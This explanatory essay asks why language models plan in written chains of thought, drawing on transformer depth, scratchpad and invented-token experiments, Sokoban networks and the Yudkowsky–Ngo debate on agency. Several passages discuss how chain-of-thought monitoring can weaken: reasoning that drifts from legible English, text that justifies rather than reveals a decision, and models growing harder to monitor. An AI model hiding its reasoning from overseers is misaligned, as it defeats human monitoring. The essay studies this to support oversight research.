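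Researchers disagree about what changed with Astra. Subramani at first suspected contamination, meaning that OpenAI had trained the model on the problems used to test it. He largely dropped this idea after Astra answered questions he had just made up, and contamination can't explain its lead on randomly generated programs either. Contamination could still have raised Astra's score on competition mathematics, whose problems predate the model. Shortcuts probably explain some of the results too, but Astra kept most of its lead on LatentMathBench after the benchmark's creator removed the ones he had found.

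Subramani reports OpenAI's explanation that Astra is simply more intelligent, and that neither recurrence nor training against the chain of thought is responsible. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain anything, because something specific must let the model retrieve more facts and do more with them in one pass. A model could be just as intelligent by doing that work in writing.

### Perplexity

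Better pretraining could provide the missing mechanism. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and developers measure how well it does this by its perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4. That is the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

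In pretraining, the model can't write notes before it predicts a token. Many texts give the result of a calculation without the steps, or mention a person's mother without first repeating the person's name. To predict such tokens well, the network has to do the intermediate steps within one forward pass. Training that lowers perplexity may therefore teach a model to make better use of its layers, even though nobody intended to teach it to reason without writing.

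This could explain the link that Pachocki and his co-authors at OpenAI found between lower perplexity and better reasoning without a chain of thought. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. In December 2026, draganover collected further evidence for the link and asked all the leading developers to publish, as OpenAI has done, how their models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without a chain of thought.

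This correlation can't show how much of the improvement comes from better use of the layers. Models with lower perplexity are usually larger, so they tend to have more layers and more knowledge. A model that knows more facts will answer more multi-hop questions correctly even if it can't follow longer chains. But depth has grown slowly across the industry, so extra layers alone are unlikely to explain a large improvement in a single year.

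### Astra and the earlier trend

Astra does better without a chain of thought (CoT) than its perplexity would predict from the trend in earlier models. According to draganover's post, architectural improvements can raise no-CoT ability further than lower perplexity alone would, and Astra's reported looping is an example. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Astra lies about 6.6 standard deviations above a line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark, and that the later GPT-6.2 Astra lies about 8 above on another.

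Barlark also explains why OpenAI's own graph shows no such gap. OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its line, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes Astra look normal. Leaving Astra out is a better test of whether it departs from the earlier trend. The number of standard deviations is harder to interpret, because it depends on how closely the earlier models follow the line. If they follow it very closely, even a modest improvement can be many standard deviations above it.

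Subramani hypothesizes that looping helps far more than its effect on depth suggests. In the example of Stevie Wonder's mother, the model identified the singer at layer 30, too late to use the facts in layer 20. A looped model runs layer 20 again in the second round, when the singer's name is already available, so it can use a fact stored only once. An ordinary network of the same depth would need a second copy of the fact in a later layer. Two rounds could therefore make many more chains of facts possible while only doubling the depth.

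This would fit both the multi-hop results and Astra's position above the trend, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra is looped. The hypothesis explains the results on random programs less well, since each line needs only simple arithmetic, which an ordinary network could learn to do in many of its layers. Better training data or a different design change could also put a model above the trend.

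The explanations imply different results for an ordinary transformer trained to Astra's perplexity. If pretraining is the main cause, the transformer should do about as well as Astra without a chain of thought, at least until it runs out of layers. If looping is the main cause, it should fall back to the earlier line. One could test this cleanly by training a looped and an ordinary network of equal depth on the same data until they predict text equally well, then comparing what each can solve without writing.

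## Why the intermediate steps are written in words

A model that needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows has to carry results forward in tokens, but the theorems do not require those tokens to be words. In Li and colleagues' circuit simulation, the model writes only zeros and ones. A transformer that tracks the order of five cards could use any 120 symbols for the 120 arrangements, as long as each symbol always stood for the same arrangement. The number of layers can therefore explain why a model writes intermediate tokens, but not why people can read them.

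### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Engineers found that written steps help before theorists explained why. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) noted that large models could write short programs but often could not predict what those programs would output. They suspected that part of the cause was the fixed number of layers, which gives a model no extra computation for a harder problem. They trained the model to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer, without changing its architecture.

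Their scratchpads contained hardly any English. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote the digits still to be added, the finished part of the sum and the current carry. To predict the output of a Python program, it copied each line in the order it would run, followed by the value of every variable. On small artificial programs, a trained model with 137 billion parameters gave the right output 41.5% of the time with a scratchpad and 20% without one. Models trained on sums of up to eight digits could also add some nine- and ten-digit numbers with a scratchpad, but failed completely without it.

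The model needed many examples to learn the scratchpad notation. On programs written by people, it at first solved 5% of tasks with the scratchpad, compared with 10% when answering directly, because it had only 374 tasks to learn from. After the researchers added many more examples, it solved 27% with the scratchpad.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a few sentences of reasoning in ordinary prose and an answer. Without extra training, this more than doubled the score of Google's largest PaLM model on the school word problems of GSM8K. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, since smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. A few months later, another group found that telling a model to think step by step had a similar effect.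 Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024, as a specialised extension of that trick.

The next step was reinforcement learning, as Nye and colleagues had proposed. They suggested rewarding a model for correct answers and reducing the reward as the scratchpad got longer. At OpenAI, a project called RLSlow produced convincing results in mid-2023. Pachocki writes that this training unlocked an ability that pretrained models already had, "to form their own chains of thought".

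Most of the theorems about generated tokens date from 2023 or later, the main exception being the 2019 proof about simulating Turing machines. The later theorems explain a success that people already knew about, so they support the architecture explanation less than a successful prediction would. But the idea behind that explanation did guide the practice from the start, because Nye and colleagues designed the scratchpad to get around the fixed number of layers. The switch from special notation to English was more practical, made because models could already write English.

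### Whether the wording matters

Wei and colleagues tried to find out what made their worked examples effective. In one variation, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, and did no better than when it answered directly. In another, it wrote only the equation, which helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K. They concluded that expressing the steps in natural language seems to have some benefit.

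These tests don't separate language from depth. Dots carry no results back to the first layer. An equation does, but the model must work out how all the quantities are related before writing it, and has no tokens for that work. A cleaner test would keep every intermediate result and change only the notation. Wei and colleagues varied the style of the English by having three people independently write the reasoning for the same examples, one of whom also wrote a much terser version. All the versions beat direct answers by a wide margin, so the benefit did not depend on particular phrases.

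### Habits from human text

A model's pretraining data includes solutions in which people work through problems. To predict the words after "carry the 1", the model has to treat the phrase roughly as a person would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the result a "natural language prior". The model interprets the words the same way when it later reads its own reasoning. Because it can already write and read English, it can use English to record intermediate results without further training.

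Writing out steps also helps models because of how their pretraining data is organized, regardless of how many layers they have. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, point out that a document usually covers a few closely related topics. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't describe the capital's climate. A model trained on these pages learns both facts without having to connect them. When asked about the climate of France's capital, it can write "the capital of France is Paris" and then draw on what it learned about Paris.

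In their mathematical version, a variable $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, so the probability of $C$ given $A$ is

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

The training data show $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, but never $A$ with $C$. Prystawski and colleagues prove that an idealised learner then has no information about the missing pair and gives all $k$ possible values of $C$ the same probability. If it goes through $B$ first, its estimate becomes

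$$\lambda\, P(C \mid A) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{k}$$

for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which is closer to the truth. Suppose the true probability is 90%, $C$ has two possible values and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The direct estimate is 50% and the estimate through $B$ is 82%.

The proof puts no limit on what the learner can compute, so a neural network with any number of layers could have the same problem. But it assumes that training pulls the learner slightly towards uniform guesses. Prystawski and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on data from artificial networks of 100 variables, leaving out certain pairs of variables. Writing intermediate variables improved predictions for the missing pairs only when each training sample contained variables close together in the network. The models did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers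 chose them.

This is another possible explanation for some experiments in which models do better when they can write. A two-hop question needs few layers, but a model may still fail it in one pass because nothing in its training required using the two facts together. This explanation works less well for long calculations such as random arithmetic, where every step is familiar and the difficulty grows with the number of steps.

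### Why a private code is hard to learn

Reinforcement learning could in principle replace English with a more efficient code, since the reward usually depends only on the final answer. One obstacle is how a model produces tokens. Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the result. If the model fed a vector from one forward pass into the next instead of a token, gradients could flow back through the vector, and training could adjust it in any useful direction, whether or not people could interpret it.

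A token interrupts the flow of gradients, because the software picks it from a fixed list and it can't be adjusted by a small amount. Redwood Research notes that no gradients therefore pass from one forward pass back to the previous one. Reinforcement learning can still make the tokens that the model wrote more or less likely, so it searches mostly among texts that resemble what the pretrained model would already write.

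Suppose a model would benefit from using "banana" to mean "carry the 1". It would have to write "banana" at the right moment and then read it as a carry. A pretrained model does neither, so training almost never produces a case to reward. Small departures from normal English, such as dropping articles or shortening phrases in ways the model still understands, are easier to reach. A long series of them could eventually produce text that is hard for people to follow.

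Nye and colleagues mention that writing intermediate results as tokens, rather than passing them on as vectors, keeps small errors in the activations from building up from step to step. The model picks each token from a limited number of options, which removes those errors. This favours a discrete code for long calculations, but any set of symbols would have the same advantage, whether or not it was a human language.

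### When the wording drifts

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it examples of how to reason. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. But the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The paper links the mixing to the pretraining data, which were mainly in English and Chinese.

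R1-Zero fits the account based on pretraining quite well. Rewards for correct answers were not enough to keep its text tidy, but it still wrote in Chinese and English, which it had learned from people, rather than in an entirely private code. The experiment can't show what much longer training would have done.

DeepSeek then worked to make the reasoning of its next model, R1, more readable. It first trained the model on thousands of examples in a conversational, human style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included reasoning by R1-Zero that human annotators had filtered and corrected. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that this reward lowered the model's performance. R1's reasoning is therefore readable partly because DeepSeek chose to give up some accuracy to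 make the product easier to read.

Pachocki says OpenAI rewards the outcome and avoids supervising the chain of thought, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. When the company released o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly to prevent later pressure to make it look acceptable. Leaving the reasoning unsupervised helps keep it candid but doesn't reward clear English. This policy has also become harder to follow, because agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

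Rewards can also affect the reasoning indirectly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including when graders see the chain of thought by accident. Another is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes the style of the answer can change the reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models drifted from legible English after training on outcomes, and expect the risk to grow as developers use more computation for such training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that pretraining still shapes the chain of thought more than reasoning training does, but that this could change.

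### Reasoning in invented tokens

A developer can also replace the words deliberately. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary. The tokens started with random vectors and no meaning. The model had to write up to 128 of them, instead of sentences, before its answer. Each token can carry at most six bits, since $2^6 = 64$.

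To give the tokens a use, the researchers built training texts that contained a question, a normal written solution, a row of new tokens and the answer. They changed the attention mask so that the new tokens could attend to the written solution but the answer could not, which meant the solution could help with the answer only through what the network stored at the new tokens. The model then learned to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both steps, the researchers applied reinforcement learning.

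The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The token counts include the answer.

| Training | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Answers without reasoning | 85.8% | 394 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| New tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
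| New tokens, written solutions only | 88.0% | 173 |
| New tokens, written solutions, then reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |

Reasoning in the new tokens scored within two points of written reasoning and used less than a tenth as many tokens, so most of the benefit on these problems doesn't require words. But the model needed the help of written solutions to learn to use the new tokens. With reinforcement learning alone, it did worse than a model trained to answer without reasoning, as one would expect if a private code is hard to discover by trial and error. Ramji and colleagues suggest that learning the tokens from scratch would take much more data and computation.

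The role of the new tokens is less clear. Shuffling them lowered accuracy by about 8 points, so they were more than interchangeable filler, though the unfamiliar order may also have confused the model. A few tokens appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as with words in human languages. The researchers take this as a sign of a learned "reasoning language", but many processes produce such a pattern, so it is weak evidence that the tokens have stable meanings. The experiment also did not measure how much of the gain came from the extra sequential steps and how much from the extra positions at which the network could compute.

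The method has also not replaced long written reasoning. On the harder problems of the 2025 AIME, the model with new tokens scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% with written reasoning. It used an average of 3,438 tokens, at most 128 of which could be new ones, so nearly all of its output was still ordinary text.

### Written steps as stored state

Even when the steps are in plain English, they need not describe how the model got from one to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that reasoning tokens are best understood as the state of a computation, meaning the information it needs to continue. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person loses all memory of what has happened in the room. In each interval the person can read the board, think and add one word. The board would fill with useful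 intermediate results, but it would not show the thinking within each interval, and some words might be abbreviations that only their writer understood.

The stored keys and values also last from one pass to the next, but the network could recompute them all from the text.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between state and explanation with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. It starts with $C_0 = 1$, and each later number depends on all the earlier ones:

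$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

A program that writes down each number it computes produces 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. It needs the first five numbers to compute the sixth, since $14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42$, but a reader who saw only the sequence would not learn the formula. Two other programs would work equally well. One could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second. The other could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 when it reads, so that the page showed 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52.

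A chain of thought could leave out steps or use words in unusual senses. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models omitted a factor that had affected their answer, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave correct answers. These results show that readable text can be a poor guide to the computation, but not that models usually use a hidden code. Levy and colleagues suggest that pretraining may favour text whose ordinary meaning matches its role in the computation. An elaborate code would also take extra work to write and read.

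Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the distinction but see more value in the text. Language models learn from human writing, which often includes the reasoning behind a result as well as the result. A chain of thought that imitates this style can therefore also explain the model's reasoning. Levy and colleagues doubt that one text can always both support the model's computation and explain it well. The most useful notes for the next step may be too compressed for a reader to follow, while a full explanation spends tokens on things the model doesn't need.

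### Computing an answer and justifying it

Some text that looks like reasoning contributes nothing to the answer. Wei and colleagues showed this by changing their worked examples to put the reasoning after the answer. The models then did about as well as they did with no reasoning. In a transformer, later text can't affect an earlier token, so reasoning written after an answer can justify it but can't help compute it.

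Reasoning written before an answer can still be a justification for a choice the model has already made. The model that has to free space on a server might write that a billing program reads the logs, and only then work out that it should compress the folder instead of deleting it. Or it might already have chosen compression while processing the request, and mention the billing program because people usually give reasons for such choices.

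The limit on sequential computation explains the text only in the first case. In the second, the model could already make the decision in one pass, so the text must have another cause, such as patterns learned in pretraining or training that rewards helpful-looking answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a user asks an ordinary chat model to show its reasoning, that reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output.

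One way to tell the cases apart is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, Korbak and colleagues suggest, the model may mostly not be using the text to reach its answer. But a change in the answer does not prove that the model needed the text. If someone edited the server model's notes to read "no program uses the logs," the model might delete the folder, even though it would have spotted the danger without any notes. So it is still necessary to test the model with the text removed.

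Ramji and colleagues' results suggest that the same model can write both kinds of text. When they cut off its written reasoning after 32 tokens, its score on the 500 mathematics problems fell from 92.6% to 80.8%. The model needed the rest of the reasoning for some problems but could solve most without it. The test understates how much the model relies on writing, because the model could still write some of its working in the answer.

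If models wrote only as much as their limited depth required, a deeper model would write less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests two Ouro models with different numbers of rounds through their layers. Going from four rounds to eight doubles the depth of each pass, but the written reasoning stayed about the same length on most of the eight tasks. This suggests that learned patterns largely determine how much these models write. But Ouro normally runs four rounds, so it probably never learned to write less with eight. A model trained from the start with more depth, and with a small penalty for each token it wrote, would better show how much of the text it needs.

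## Architecture or the nature of agency

When a model fails without its written plan, the cause could be the transformer architecture. It could also be, as the rival view holds, that all competent agents need explicit plans.

A fact about the nature of agency would hold for every competent agent, whether it runs on a transformer, another kind of network or a brain, because it would follow from what reaching a hard goal requires. One such fact might be that an agent has to take account of the consequences of its actions. But a transformer's top-layer results return to its first layer only as tokens because of how the network is wired, and engineers can change the wiring.

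### Search over consequences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, argued for a deep fact about the nature of agency in a 2021 written exchange with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher. The argument concerns an ability Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, which is looking for actions whose results would score well by some standard, as a cat finds movements that end with a caught mouse. This is different from the moral theory of the same name.

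Yudkowsky argues that because the world is complex, even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour that varies with the situation. A rulebook with the right response to every situation would be unmanageably large, and he uses this to explain why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. A system that models the world and works out which actions lead to the goal can be far smaller, and can also handle new situations. He therefore expects that training a system hard enough on difficult problems will produce something that searches over consequences. His main example is evolution, which shaped people to survive on the savannah and produced a species that went to the moon.

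The results on universal plans support the step about rulebooks for some planning problems, but not for the blocks world, where a short list of rules is enough. The argument is strongest for goals that take a system through situations that share little structure.

Yudkowsky predicted that the first very capable systems would use search, because he thought training would find such designs most easily. He did not claim that search is logically necessary. When Ngo summarised him as saying what a capable AI "will need to" do, he objected that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space".

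Yudkowsky's argument also leaves open where the search happens. A cat may catch a mouse mostly through learned reflexes, with little search at the time. He replies that the reflexes all serve to catch the mouse because earlier failures adjusted them, so much of the search happened in the cat's past. He also complained that other people recognise consequentialism only when someone is explicitly thinking, in language, about what would have which consequence. He told Ngo that what matters is "the work you're trying to do", however a system does it. A plan in text, a plan in activations and a set of habits left over from earlier search would all fit his claim.

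Ngo doubted that good results always come from comparing many complete plans. Someone who writes a poem line by line, he pointed out, may look only a few words ahead and still end up with a highly polished whole. GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little agency, and Ngo thought that AI systems might likewise become very good at mathematics or science well before they pursued goals in the world. Yudkowsky replied that the skills needed for mathematics or science and for pursuing goals have too much in common for that to happen by default, just as a system that has learned to drive red cars can almost certainly drive blue ones.

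Ngo also asked what the theory had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky pointed to everyday facts, for example that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. He added that there are only two major examples of general optimisation, evolution and humans, so anyone reasoning about it has to rely mostly on facts already known.

The argument did not imply that agents would plan in writing, so written planning is not a good test of it. Korbak recalls that about ten years earlier, at the start of the deep learning boom, researchers expected agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors that nobody could read. He says it was very far from clear that general-purpose agents would reason in language.

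### Four questions in one

"Why do models plan in text?" combines several questions that may have different answers. The philosopher Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* argues that people who ask for an explanation often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that the answer depends on the alternative they have in mind. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India has a famine when an equally dry country has none. The reason for that difference could be that India's government failed to store enough food.

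On Lipton's account, a good explanation of why one thing happened rather than another usually names a cause that has no counterpart in the other case. Untreated syphilis causes paresis, a form of paralysis, but it can't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis if both had untreated syphilis. Similarly, the need to plan may cause agents to write plans, but it can't explain why one agent writes its plans down and another doesn't if both need to plan.

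The table separates the question about language models into four, each with its own alternative.

| Question | Alternative | Main answer | Does the answer mention the architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do models plan at all? | Acting without working out consequences | Some tasks depend on consequences, and human text and rewards teach models to consider them | No |
| Why in sequential steps? | Working everything out at once | Some steps need the results of others | No, if no method can merge the steps |
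| Why outside the activations? | Within one forward pass | A pass has limited depth, and only tokens take results back to the first layer | Yes |
| Why in words? | In private symbols | Models learn from human text | Only in part, because the architecture requires tokens of some kind |

The architecture explanation answers only the question about activations. It can seem to answer all four questions because in a language model the same text serves as the plan, the sequence of steps, the outside storage and the words.

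Lipton notes that the ideal comparison would be between a case and the same case without the effect. Nobody can observe that, so people look for a second case that is as similar as possible. Experimenters can sometimes create a more similar case than they could find. James Woodward, another philosopher of science, analyses causes in terms of interventions. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the other causes of the outcome alone. If the outcome then changes, the factor is a cause.

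An intervention here would mean training two language models on the same text, tasks and rewards, but letting only one pass vectors from its last layer back to its first. Suppose both models plan equally well.

- If the rewired model stops writing its plans, the architecture explains why the ordinary model keeps its plans outside its activations.
- If the rewired model goes on writing, something else is responsible, such as habits learned from human text.

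A third possibility is that the rewired model stops writing and plans worse. In that case, the written form would have helped the model plan in some way besides adding depth, perhaps because the model had learned to plan by imitating plans that people wrote.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers have studied planning under a different architecture most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train networks to play it. The networks had only standard components, with no explicit model of the game and no search procedure.

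Their best network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. The last layer's output goes back into the first layer on the next run, as activations instead of tokens. This gives the network nine layers of sequential computation per move. It also carries its state from one move to the next, so over 50 moves a chain of dependent steps can be about 450 layers long.

The network solved 99% of the standard test levels after a billion steps of training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to test whether it was planning. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a network's activations. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to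 targets. As the network ran, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. A probe can pick up information that a network doesn't use, so they edited the activations to make the probe read a different direction. The agent then pushed the box in the new direction in 49% of cases. In some of the other cases, that push would have made the level unsolvable. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the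 plan to groups of activations that are strong along the route a box will take.

The network's success rate rose by 4.7% when Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six extra thinking steps, during which it repeatedly received the opening position and its moves had no effect. The benefit was greatest on levels with long solutions. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network without them pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

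The network also learned on its own to get extra thinking time. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. During these circles, the plan read by the probe improves about 60% faster than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removes about three quarters of the early circles. Versions trained with a lower penalty for standing still replaced much of the circling with standing still.

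An agent that walks in circles, like a model that writes a chain of thought, takes extra external actions to get more sequential computation. But the circles don't record any of the plan. They are closer to filler tokens, except that filler also adds depth in a recurrent network, because the state returns to the first layer at every step.

The Sokoban network is limited as evidence about language models because it differs from them in several ways at once. It can output only four moves and was never trained on text, so it couldn't have written a plan whatever its architecture. It shows that planning doesn't require text, but not whether a recurrent network trained on human writing would stop using text to plan.

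Guez and colleagues came closer to an intervention when they trained different architectures on the same levels.

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers run three times | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (many layers, no loop) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Three designs that imitate planning procedures | 1% to 21% | 56% to 84% |

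The ResNet failed four times as often as the looped network, but it still solved nearly all the levels. These were the easier levels, on small boards. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a ResNet's activations also contained a plan that influenced its behaviour. As with the chess networks, these results show that a fixed number of layers can do a good deal of planning. Designs that imitated a planning procedure did worst, so engineers evidently don't have to build one in.

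The best network in Guez and colleagues' study ran three layers three times before each move. They also tested nine different layers run once, which learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good, and one layer run nine times, which did worse but also had fewer weights. Adding layers therefore worked about as well as looping for the computation before a single move. All three versions still carried their state from move to move.

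Whether the network searches is less clear than whether it plans. Bush and colleagues think its planning strongly resembles a search that runs forward and backward in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" more strictly, to mean producing several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and choosing the best. They found no competing plans present at the same time and no record of how good each plan was, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. The network may instead improve a single plan step by step, using learned rules of thumb. If so, it is a counterexample to the claim that good planners must compare alternatives, but not to the weaker claim that they must take account of consequences.

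### AlphaZero's search tree

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, stores its plans outside its network's activations, but not in words. The network takes a position and outputs an estimate of who will win and a probability for each possible move. Before each move, an ordinary program repeatedly uses these outputs to build a tree of continuations.

1. It starts at the current position and follows moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
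2. It runs the network on that position.
3. It updates its estimates for every move on the path that led there.

The program then normally plays the move it has explored most. It uses earlier results to choose which position to examine next, so the search can be much deeper than one pass through the network. A later system, MuZero, applies the same kind of search to a model of the game that it has learned itself.

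AlphaZero's search tree stores results from one pass of the network and affects what the network computes next, as tokens do for a language model. But the tree consists of moves, counts and estimates, because programmers chose that format. A network that can do only limited computation per pass may need outside storage for a long search, and that storage can take any form the rest of the system can use.

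Users can also make AlphaZero or MuZero search for longer without retraining it. GPT-3 had no such setting, and in 2021 Yudkowsky gave this as one reason to doubt that a general AI would look much like GPT-3. Reasoning models now have a rough equivalent, because they can write for longer on harder problems.

### Limited steps, loops and memory

The Sokoban network, AlphaZero and language models all do a limited amount of computation at a time, store the result and continue from it. People do the same with working memory or a sheet of paper. This similarity seems to favour the rival view, since the limit on a transformer's forward pass could be just one case of a general fact about any agent that can't think infinitely fast.

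The general fact is easy to state. Suppose one step of an agent has serial depth $d$, and even the best method for working out its plan has depth $D$. The agent then needs at least

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{D}{d} \right\rceil$$

steps, and after each one it has to keep whatever the rest of the computation will use. If $d$ is 60 and $D$ is 600, it needs ten steps. Engineers can raise $d$, and they can choose whether activations, a tree or text will carry the results. But for any fixed $d$, a long enough plan requires a loop and a memory.

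This is correct, so the architecture explanation applies to more than transformers. A different network might store the memory elsewhere, but it would still need it. But the argument does not involve goals, actions or consequences, so it applies equally to computations that have nothing to do with agency.

One standard sorting method, for example, puts 1,024 names in order in 55 rounds, each of which compares 512 pairs at once. A machine that can do ten of these rounds per step needs six steps, and it has to store the partly sorted list between steps. Nobody would call this machine an agent, but it needs a loop and a memory for the same reason as the planning agent.

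Language models also write out steps when they have nothing to decide, as when they add long numbers or trace a program, and the steps help with many kinds of long calculation. If agency were the main reason for written steps, the steps should help mainly on tasks that involve choosing actions.

A better argument for the rival view is about time, not depth. An agent acts over a long period, and when two plans are equally good it has to stick with one of them, which Ruoss and colleagues' chess network sometimes failed to do. Taufeeque and colleagues could lock the Sokoban network into one of two equally good plans by editing its activations, so activations can hold this kind of commitment. Sorting doesn't require such a commitment, so the need for it may be a real fact about agents.

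A commitment, however, requires memory rather than sequential depth. A transformer's stored keys and values can record which plan the model chose, and the higher layers can read that record at every later token. The model needs text for this only if the software discards the stored keys and values, as when an agent starts afresh from a summary of its earlier work.

### What written plans are evidence for

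An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. With $H$ for the claim that capable systems must plan and $E$ for the observation that language models write plans,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is probably close to 1, because training on human text and rewards for correct answers would produce written plans whether or not the claim is true. Suppose, for illustration, that written plans had a 95% chance of appearing if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance beforehand should then raise that to about 51%.

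Testing the model without the text gives better evidence. If it can find a safe order for a series of irreversible changes only when it writes, and filler of the same length doesn't help, it was probably using the text to work out consequences. That would support the claim that this model had to plan to do this task. We would learn little about whether capable systems in general have to plan, since the test gives the same result for long sums.

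Chess networks that choose a move in one pass are evidence against a strong version of the claim, that a capable system must search when it acts. They are compatible with Yudkowsky's version because it allows the search to happen earlier, in this case in the program that analysed the training positions. This flexibility makes his version hard to test, which was part of Ngo's complaint.

How informative the claim is also depends on what "plan" means. Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour. An agent plans to the extent that it copes with new situations, learns from relatively little data and makes good use of extra time. By this standard, an agent that is good at hard, unfamiliar problems plans almost by definition. Bush and colleagues require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences and let them guide its actions. A very capable agent could fail this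 standard, so showing that all such agents meet it requires evidence from probing and editing activations as well as from reading text.

If language models stopped writing plans, that wouldn't refute the claim either. A recurrent model that reached distant goals without writing might have plans in its activations, as the Sokoban network does. A counterexample would be a system that reached hard goals in unfamiliar situations, but whose text and activations contained no predictions of consequences that researchers could find, even if they could read the activations well. Even then, a defender could say that the search took place during training. But any training that rewards results selects for behaviour that produces them, so the claim could hardly be false if it counted training as search.
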